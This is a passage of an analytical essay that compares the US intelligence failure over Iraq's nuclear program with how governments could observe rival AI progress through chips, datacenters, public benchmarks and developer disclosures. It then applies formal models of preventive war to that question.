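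The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center did the most damage, because other agencies relied on its knowledge of conventional weapons. It judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, but the agency refused in early September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

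Tests did not settle the dispute over the tubes. A CIA contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the agencies reported this in the estimate as a rough sign that the tube was suitable for a centrifuge. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected to the method, and the contractors sent corrected results. The CIA read these as showing success at 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Energy Department was not convinced.

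Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story". Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so the statement should not have changed anyone's mind. Some analysts instead counted it as further evidence of a nuclear program, and by then almost nothing Iraq said or did could have counted as evidence against their view.

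The Iraq Survey Group later found that the tight tolerances came from Iraq's rocket program. The rockets were inaccurate, and in 2000 a committee of 17 tried to fix them. Among other changes, it cut the permitted variation in a tube's mass from 150 grams to 30. One source from the program said that members were tightening specifications mainly to look effective, and several said engineers feared the minister in charge, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh. Iraq wanted the tubes anodized and carefully packed because an earlier batch from Germany had corroded outdoors.

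The group acknowledged that this explanation does not fully explain why Iraq, shortly before the war, accepted cruder tubes made at home while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic momentum, and found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter rotor. The American analysts had assumed that a buyer who asked for such precision must need it, but officials in a frightened bureaucracy might ask for more precision than they need.

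### The uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate. The agencies mentioned the deal in the body of the estimate but left it out of their main judgments. INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

The deal would have mattered less than it sounded. Iraq already had about 550 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at its Tuwaitha research center, where the IAEA checked it once a year. With a secret supply, Iraq could have avoided those checks, but it would still have needed thousands of working centrifuges to make a bomb.

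In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no contract to sell uranium to Iraq, but also described a 1999 meeting with an Iraqi delegation that he thought wanted to discuss uranium. On 9 October, days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that purported to document such a deal. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies for several months, even after INR had warned that the papers might be fakes. On 28 January 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa.

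Once the IAEA received the papers, its experts quickly saw that they were forgeries. The papers had forged signatures, gave officials the wrong titles, and referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA recalled its three reports in April, after the invasion had begun. The Iraq Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. It came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned it down.

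### What the inspectors reported

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported to the Security Council on 218 inspections at 141 sites. In his statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said there was "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He also reported that the Niger documents were not authentic, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

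The inspectors had evidence the American agencies did not have. They had read the rocket program's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, interviewed Iraqi engineers and tested samples. They had also seen that industry at most sites had deteriorated badly since the 1980s. After a little over three months, they understood the nuclear program better than Washington did after years of satellite photographs and intercepts.

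ElBaradei spoke of "inherent uncertainties" in any inspection and did not claim to have proved that there was no program. He meant to continue the work. At the same meeting, thirteen days before the invasion began, the Council heard that the remaining disarmament questions would take months to resolve, rather than weeks or years, according to the United Nations record.

The Iraq Survey Group confirmed ElBaradei's main finding. Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it had declined ever since as equipment decayed and scientists left. The group worked with an occupying army in the country and Iraqi officials in custody, but its leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that he could not entirely exclude hidden stocks of other weapons from before 1991, RFE/RL reported. He did not believe there were any.

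### Why the agencies were wrong

The WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments, the Arms Control Association reported. The commission thought it was understandable to suspect Iraq given Saddam's record, but it faulted the agencies for letting the suspicion harden until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. The president's daily briefings made this worse, because repeated short items on the same subject looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from one source.

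The Senate committee had reached much the same view in July 2004 and called the problem groupthink. A British review under Lord Butler, published the same month, found that the government's public dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. But Butler defended the British claim about African uranium because he found that it rested on separate intelligence about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. Iraqi officials said the visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad.

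The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that all these inquiries relied too much on hindsight. He argued in 2006 that the agencies' conclusion had been plausible, and that better analysis would have made them less certain without reversing it. The dissents partly support him. Even INR, which dissented, believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire nuclear capabilities, and the Iraq Survey Group found no such program. But an analyst who judged the tubes correctly would have had little evidence left that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, so careful work could have changed the nuclear finding a good deal.

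The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. Poor methods alone can't explain why the findings became so much more certain in 2002. The tubes, which were new evidence in 2001, explain part of the change, but not why analysts became so reluctant to check them. Analysts had missed a hidden program before 1991 and feared missing another. They also knew that their government was considering war. Either could have influenced them without anyone giving an order.

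### Did Saddam want to be misread?

Iraq caused some of the confusion itself. According to the National Security Archive, Saddam confirmed in interviews after his capture that he had wanted to keep his enemies, above all Iran, unsure of what weapons he had. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* calls Iran the "pre-eminent motivator" of his wish to rebuild his weapons one day. Many Iraqi officials were unsure too. According to *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, a US military news report from DVIDS, Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had ordered chemical attacks on the Kurds, was convinced that the weapons were gone, but many of his colleagues never stopped believing that they existed.

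But according to the same Iraq Survey Group volume, Saddam's main aim was to get United Nations sanctions lifted, and for that he had to persuade the world that he had disarmed. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why this was so hard. Each new admission about past weapons showed that Iraq had lied before, which made the end of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also had trouble making his subordinates carry out his policy. Because his government couldn't give a convincing account of itself, it looked to outsiders much as if it had something to hide.

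A deliberate bluff by Saddam explains little of the mistake about Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq openly denied having one, and the American case rested on the aluminum tubes and the memory of 1991. Saddam's wish to worry Iran does more to explain the doubts about his chemical and biological weapons.

### Did the mistake cause the war?

Historians disagree about whether fear of an unseen program drove the United States to attack Iraq, and whether better intelligence could have changed that decision. Both would have to be true to conclude that the United States attacked because it couldn't see what Iraq was doing. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the historians into a security school and a hegemony school, and warns that they have seen only a fraction of the documents.

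According to the security school, Washington had lived with the risk from Iraq for a decade, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it seem intolerable. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Bush went to war to remove Saddam, his weapons and his links to terrorists. Jervis saw little reason to doubt that Bush and his colleagues sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who have also built a formal model of such wars, emphasize the nuclear question more than the others do. They argue on Duck of Minerva that the main motive was to prevent a suspected Iraqi bomb, because Washington expected it to shift the balance of power quickly and by a large amount.

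Scholars in the hegemony school think the weapons were mostly a pretext. Ahsan Butt argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for overwhelming power after the 2001 attacks, and chose Iraq because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. Butt quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, saying on the day of the attacks that the country needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong". Others in this school, such as Stephen Walt and Andrew Bacevich, think the United States was trying to remake the Middle East as a region of capitalist democracies. If they are right, the United States would still have had its main reason to invade after a correct estimate of Iraq's weapons, though the war would have been harder to justify.

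The order of events favors the second view somewhat. Senators asked for the estimate when the administration was already arguing for action, so it can't have started the push for war. The agencies also didn't describe an emergency, since they thought Iraq had no bomb and would probably not have one for about five years. ElBaradei then contradicted their main evidence in public, and the invasion went ahead within two weeks. By March, though, the troops were in place, and officials who remembered how much inspectors had missed before 1991 may have seen little reason to trust the inspectors' findings. We therefore can't infer much from the officials' response about what they would have done with the same evidence a year earlier.

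Comparing Iraq with North Korea doesn't settle the question either. The CIA believed in 2002 that North Korea already had nuclear weapons, but the United States attacked Iraq, which it thought had none. A preventive motive would predict that, but so would Butt's account, because Iraq was the easier target.

A correct nuclear estimate alone would probably not have stopped the war. The agencies would still have told Bush, with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If the agencies had been right about all three kinds of weapon, he would have found it much harder to win over Congress and his allies, even if he had other aims.

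Uncertainty was also only part of the problem, because most American intelligence agencies had given the country's leaders a definite answer about Iraq that was wrong. In an unclassified paper released in October 2002, the CIA told the public that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. An honest statement of how thin the evidence was would have left more doubt and might have made the war harder to justify.

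No nuclear test or announcement figured in the decision to invade Iraq, and the administration did not intend to wait for one. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned that the "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud. The nearest thing to a threshold was "reconstitution", which the agencies defined as being in the process of restoring the ability to enrich uranium. A state can reach that stage before it has made any fissile material or run a centrifuge, so outsiders can observe little except what it buys. Iraq appeared to have reached it because it had ordered parts that were actually for rockets.

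## How much outsiders can see of AI progress by comparison

Purchases are also the easiest part of an AI program to watch from abroad. To build a leading AI model, a company needs a very large number of specialized chips and enough electricity to run them. It uses the chips for training, the long computation that turns data into a working model. It then tests the model and decides whether to release it, and its government may find a military use for it. These steps correspond loosely to the stages of a nuclear program.

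| Stage | Program | What outsiders can see | How soon | How far off they can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Nuclear | Uranium purchases, reactors and enrichment plants, once someone finds them | Two years late at Dimona; after the 1991 war for Iraq's main centrifuge sites | They can miss a whole plant |
| Inputs | AI | Large data centers, their cooling equipment, chip sales | Within months | About a factor of two for one site; more if a country rents chips abroad |
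| Process | Nuclear | Whether a known reactor is running | About a year late for the first large Soviet reactor | Estimates of Dimona's plutonium run from 7 to 40 kg a year |
| Process | AI | Whether a building is running, but not what its chips are computing | Within months | Training and ordinary commercial use look alike |
| Demonstration | Nuclear | The explosion | Five days in 1949; minutes to days now | Yield by a factor of two to five; the 1979 flash is still in dispute |
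| Demonstration | AI | Public releases and test scores | On a date the developer chooses | Between 5 and 66 hours on one common measure |
| Possession | Nuclear | Almost nothing without spies, leaks or defectors | Often years late | A probable false positive on North Korea that lasted over a decade |
| Possession | AI | Almost nothing without spies, leaks or the developer's help | When the developer allows it | Pace of progress between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, even with inside access |
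| Military effect | Nuclear | Aircraft and missile flights, but not whether a warhead fits | After deployment | 90 to 300 warheads for Israel |
| Military effect | AI | Little, because military and civilian systems look alike | Perhaps only when a state uses it | Nobody has agreed on a unit |

### Chips and power

The best recent example of measuring inputs from outside comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought commercial satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can use.

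The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have too few cooling towers to house powerful AI chips, so counting buildings alone would overestimate the site's capacity. Cottier and Bye left that zone out and estimated the capacity of the other four finished buildings at 286 megawatts. Water vapor above a cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" around fans that moved while the satellite was taking its picture, led them to conclude that three buildings were running.

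They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside: about 105,000 of a model called the 910C and 8,000 of an older one. To compare them with American chips, they converted them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips come to

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

The Chinese data center at Horinger has an estimated total capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Private researchers without spies could therefore be confident about which site was bigger, and by roughly how much, within three months of the August photographs.

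American agencies had nothing this good on Iraq in 1990. But Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger, and its own documents describe the servers there. Sales figures offer a partial check on hidden sites. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of the newer chips by the end of March 2026, and by August Horinger had used about 11 percent of them, so the rest must be somewhere else. Huawei also publishes its plans for future chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) uses those plans and estimates of the company's output to conclude that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

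A count of buildings in China still misses the computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to figures from the *South China Morning Post* in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Satellites can't show this, because a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

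### A model that the chips did not predict

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones but cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms, which a ranking of Chinese laboratories by their chips would not have captured. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers, and it also surprised many American developers.

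The surprise came when it did because DeepSeek chose to release R1. If the company had kept the model private, foreign governments would have needed a spy or a leak to learn about it.

Inputs and test scores continued to give very different estimates of how far behind China was. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in the number and quality of its chips. Both measures are useful, because a model's scores show what one copy can do and the number of chips limits how many copies a country can run.

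### What public tests measure

Outsiders can test a released model. One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR gives a model software tasks and notes how long each would take a human expert. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time.

Estimates of AI capabilities can have very large errors. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours early that year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, whereas the still-disputed yield estimates for India's explosions on 11 May 1998 differ by a factor of about six. METR's estimate was so uncertain because it had few very long tasks, it had often guessed rather than measured how long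 people would need for them, and the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set.

Forecasts have also been poor. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best model to have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later thought this was much too low. The CIA erred in the same direction when it underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have its first bomb.

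A single score also hides how uneven the progress is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check, which probably includes much of what a general or a diplomat does.

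Developers also have stronger models than the ones outsiders can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford on this point and gives an example. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that there was a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that view.

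### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Those internal scores became public because Anthropic had given METR inside access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from August to October 2026 and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the evaluators use its models for free for the work.

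METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The rate of improvement on an index that combines many test scores was 1.9 times the old one, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

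Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

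Outsiders have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The reasoning starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

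Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, and the effective labor must have risen by

2² = 4 to 3² = 9

times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but the result depends on assumptions about Anthropic's research that only the company could check.

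### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic had written down a threshold in advance. According to Cotra's summary, the company's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra chips or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

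In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, which it thought Anthropic should have called roughly two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

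In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and thought the company had already met it. On 9 November Anthropic published a document on its new model, Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day Anthropic announced in an amended filing that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the document and the amended filing are compatible, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

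Anthropic's public answer changed from no to yes in about three months, and nothing happened in between that an outsider could have recognized as the crossing. A foreign government that had chosen the same doubling as its red line could have dated the crossing to July or November, or decided that it hadn't happened yet. A numerical threshold still requires judgment if people must first agree on the baseline, the cause and whether a forecast counts. Unlike a nuclear test, the threshold of "enough material for a bomb" has the same weakness, as the American estimates of North Korea showed.

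### Arnold's four problems

In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold examines whether states could watch each other well enough for MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Arnold sees four problems.

Chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips and order sabotage when the rival was only planning a national cloud service. It might also miss a new model design, which wouldn't show up in any purchase. The Iraqi tubes and DeepSeek's R1 suggest that both errors are realistic.

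Progress may also come in bursts. A laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood it. The evidence for this is mixed so far. The speed-up at Anthropic had been under way for about a year when METR reported it. A year is long enough for a rival to react, but the delay also shows how late the public can find out.

Arnold expects AI development to be spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing advanced models, and the tools that might help monitor them all don't exist yet. The largest projects may be easier to monitor as long as they need a data center the size of Colossus 2. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to spy on because their security is lax, while the Chinese companies that release their models openly save American analysts some work.

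The last problem is that close observation requires espionage, and a spy who can judge a rival's progress can often steal it. Anthropic's redactions are good evidence of this, because the company withheld the most informative material to keep it from helping competitors. Nuclear secrets were valuable to spies too, but nobody could learn how to build an enrichment plant from a satellite photograph of one. A government might respond harshly to such spying, or release false information to make its program look less advanced. Israel made a crude attempt at this when it claimed that its nuclear site at Dimona was a textile plant.

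### Military and civilian AI

A government that knew exactly how good a rival's models were might still not know what the rival's armed forces could do with them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are almost identical, and because AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn far more than an agreement required.

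Nuclear technology shares the first difficulty, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. It mostly avoids the second, because an inspector at a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft. To find out what an AI model was for, an inspector would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for the large models that other products depend on.

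They expect AI to make civilian and military technology even harder to tell apart. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armies quickly turned commercially available drones into weapons. They think a similar conversion with AI could take hours rather than months, because it might only require retraining the software.

Governments can sometimes make the difference visible again. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would require military AI to use distinct hardware or carry technical markers. But both governments had their own reasons to build silos, which protected the missiles from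 attack. A state would gain much less from marking its military AI, and one that wanted to hide its strength would have a good reason not to.

### Judging a claim of AGI

RAND has used role-playing exercises to explore what American officials might do if someone claimed to have reached AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Exercises in this series take two hours and have ten to 16 players, chosen for their careers and knowledge, according to a companion report on another scenario, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

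The players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. The players had to decide whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company was right. The company had an obvious interest in the answer, as India's government did when it announced the yields of its tests.

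The players' advice depended heavily on their assumptions. Their definition of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about China were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last.

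An exercise like this can't show what real officials would do under pressure, but it suggests that better evidence would not have settled the argument. In 1949 the scientists who examined the Soviet debris all knew what an atomic explosion was, so enough measurements could convince them that one had happened. As Smith and colleagues note, people have not agreed on what AGI is, so the players could have learned everything about the company's model and still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

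### What the developers publish

AI companies now tell outsiders more about their work than any secret nuclear program did. The Soviet Union didn't admit to its first test even after Truman had announced it. Anthropic, by contrast, volunteered internal data in *When AI builds itself* showing that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Vaynman and Volpe assume that progress toward AGI will remain fairly visible because companies lead the work and profit from publicity, but they concede that visible commercial work could provide cover for military work.

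Companies choose what to publish, and they sometimes have reasons to be inaccurate. A company that is selling shares gains from appearing to move fast, while a company whose own safety rules become stricter at a threshold has a reason to report that it is still below that threshold. Anthropic was in both positions in November 2026. It and its competitors could also stop publishing at any time, especially if their governments came to treat AI research as a military secret.

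At present, though, a foreign government can measure a rival's large data centers better than American analysts measured Soviet uranium, and public releases give it a rough idea of the rival's abilities every few months. American analysts had no such regular indication of Soviet abilities before August 1949. But AI has no equivalent of the debris that filter paper collected from the first Soviet test, which the Soviets had not announced and could not undo. A government that relied on public releases in the autumn of 2026 could easily have missed the speed-up at Anthropic.

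## Does uncertainty about a rival's progress prevent attacks or invite them?

Mazarr expects a government that is unsure of a rival's progress to be less likely to attack, while Kreps expects it to be more likely. Both effects are real, and simple arithmetic shows when each is likely to outweigh the other.

### A rule for attacking

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. If the rival succeeds, the government loses L. An attack costs C and always works. Attacking is then better than doing nothing when

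p × L > C

or when p is greater than C/L. Let war cost 10 units. If the rival's success would cost 50, the government should attack only if p is above 10/50, or 20 percent. If it would cost 500, the required probability falls to 2 percent.

The units are invented, but the example shows why weak evidence reassures some people and alarms others. If the chance is 5 percent, a government that fears a loss of 50 has reason to hold back, while one that fears a loss of 500 has reason to go to war. Mazarr's argument that nobody would start a war on poor intelligence works for the first government. If superintelligence would decide everything, as some people expect, governments would be in the second position and his argument would fail.

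If the attack has only an even chance of working, the required probabilities double, to 40 and 4 percent. Burdette and Demelash also consider whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway. Leaders who do will see less added harm in fighting now.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait for better information. Suppose p is 30 percent and the loss is 50. The government loses 10 if it attacks now and an average of 15 (0.3 × 50) if it never attacks. Waiting is much better than either if the truth is certain to come out in time, because the government then attacks only if the threat is real and loses an average of 3 (0.3 × 10).

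It gets worse if the rival might finish before anyone notices. Let x be the chance of that, given that the threat is real. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.3 × [x × L + (1 − x) × 10]

| Chance that a real threat is completed unseen | Cost of waiting, if the loss is 50 | Cost of waiting, if the loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 32.4 |
| 60% | 10.2 | 91.2 |

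An immediate attack carries a loss of 10 in every row. If the rival's success would cause a loss of 50, waiting is better until the chance of missing that success is nearly 60 percent. If it would cause a loss of 500, a 5 percent chance is enough to make an immediate attack look better.

Doubt about whether the rival is dangerous lowers p and favors restraint, but doubt about whether anyone would notice in time raises x and favors haste. A threshold that outsiders can't see mainly affects x.

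### When the rival knows it is being watched

In this arithmetic, the rival does not respond. Political scientists and economists have built formal models in which the rival chooses whether to build a weapon, knowing that the other side is watching and may attack.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model how poor visibility into a rival's weapons investment causes both arming and war. In the model, a state could shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If its rival is certain to see any investment, the state expects an attack and doesn't invest, so there is peace. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

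*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds a second kind of doubt, about why a suspect refuses inspection. The suspect can prove its innocence by opening its sites to inspectors, but some regimes would rather be attacked than open up, because inspection would humiliate them at home. The attacker doesn't know which kind of regime it faces. Its intelligence system is right with a known probability, and it would rather attack by mistake than leave a bomb alone.

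In the worked example, the intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, and there is a 90 percent chance that the regime never opens its sites. Such a regime builds a bomb with a probability of 82 percent, so the odds of a bomb are about 4.6 to 1 before any intelligence arrives. Because the intelligence is right four times as often as it is wrong, a report of "no bomb" divides those odds by four. That still leaves a 53 percent chance of a bomb, so the attacker sometimes strikes anyway. A regime that has built nothing is attacked 37.5 percent of the time even when the intelligence correctly reports no bomb.

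That number is less alarming than it sounds, because it describes a rare situation. The whole sequence, in which a regime refuses inspection, builds nothing, is correctly reported to have built nothing and is attacked anyway, has a probability of

0.9 × 0.18 × 0.8 × 0.375 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. The effect of better intelligence is more important. In the example the overall chance of an attack is 73 percent. With the same payoffs and intelligence that is right 90 percent of the time, the model's equations give 18 percent. A regime that expects to be caught builds a bomb only 11 percent of the time, so the attacker rarely has a reason to strike, and it hesitates even when its intelligence reports a bomb. Most of the fall happens abruptly, at an accuracy of about 86 percent. Real governments surely don't change their behavior at a precise point like that, but the direction of the effect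 is plausible.

Oddly, the suspect therefore gains from being spied on well, and might even want to leak information. But Ma and Biran (2023) show that better intelligence doesn't necessarily help the suspect if the attacker keeps its quality secret. Governments usually do keep it secret. When Washington showed India one of its satellite photographs in 1995, India learned to hide its test preparations.

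### Growing suspicion

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a nuclear program with two stages. In each period, the state has some chance of completing its current stage, and a watching state sometimes learns which stage that is. If the watching state learns that the program is in the second stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the program is still in the first, its suspicion falls. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, and after enough periods without information it may attack without knowing the stage.

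Suppose the state has a 10 percent chance each year of finishing the first stage, and then a 20 percent chance each year of finishing the second. Under Bas and Coe's formula, after one year without news the watcher believes there is an 8 percent chance that the program is in its second stage. That probability rises to 26 percent after five years but never exceeds 44 percent, because a program that had been in the second stage for long would probably have produced a bomb by now, and the model assumes that everyone would know. A watcher willing to attack at 20 percent would do so after the fourth year without news, while one that needed 50 percent would never attack.

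The more power the watching state stands to lose, the sooner it attacks and the more common mistaken wars become. Better monitoring generally makes it wait longer and makes mistaken wars rarer. But better monitoring can raise or lower the total number of wars, because it also detects more programs that really are advanced. It can even help a state get the bomb, since each report that the program is still at an early stage persuades the watching state to wait longer.

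*Known Unknowns* offers a more comforting view of good intelligence, in which a state that expects detection doesn't start a program. In Bas and Coe's model, the state always works on its program, because its rival tolerates early work and attacks only when success seems near. The record fits their model better. The United States knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant for years and did not attack it, and being watched did not deter Pakistan. But the model leaves out negotiated deals, which Pakistan and others were sometimes offered.

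### When doubt protects

A well-known model in Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) gives the opposite result. In it, a big power faces a small one that may or may not be armed. Some leaders of the big power would never attack and some always would. The rest are opportunists, who attack an unarmed country but leave an armed one alone unless they think its leader is crazy enough to do something like give weapons to terrorists. The model assumes that inspectors are cheap and never wrong.

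If inspectors always reveal the truth, the small power has a strong reason to arm, because the opportunists will attack it if they find it defenseless. It has less need of real weapons if it can keep others unsure whether it is armed, because that uncertainty protects it. Ambiguity can leave both countries better off, although some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed.

As Jelnov and colleagues point out, the attacker in their model wants to strike if the rival has a bomb to destroy, while Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist wants to strike if the rival doesn't have one. The two models describe different periods in a weapons program. Doubt about a rival's progress gives others a reason to attack early, while it is still building a weapon it can't yet use, but a reason to hold off once it may have one that works.

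Neither effect is reliable. Saddam Hussein's enemies were unsure whether he had chemical weapons, and this did not protect him in 2003. These models also all assume that governments know roughly how large the coming shift in power will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on such shifts, instead has states estimate the future from past and present strength. It finds that war still happens, but less often than the usual models predict. That supports Mazarr to some extent, since nobody knows what AGI would do to the balance of power. This support is weaker if leaders are sure that the shift will be enormous and unsure only of the date.

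### Attacks on nuclear programs since 1941

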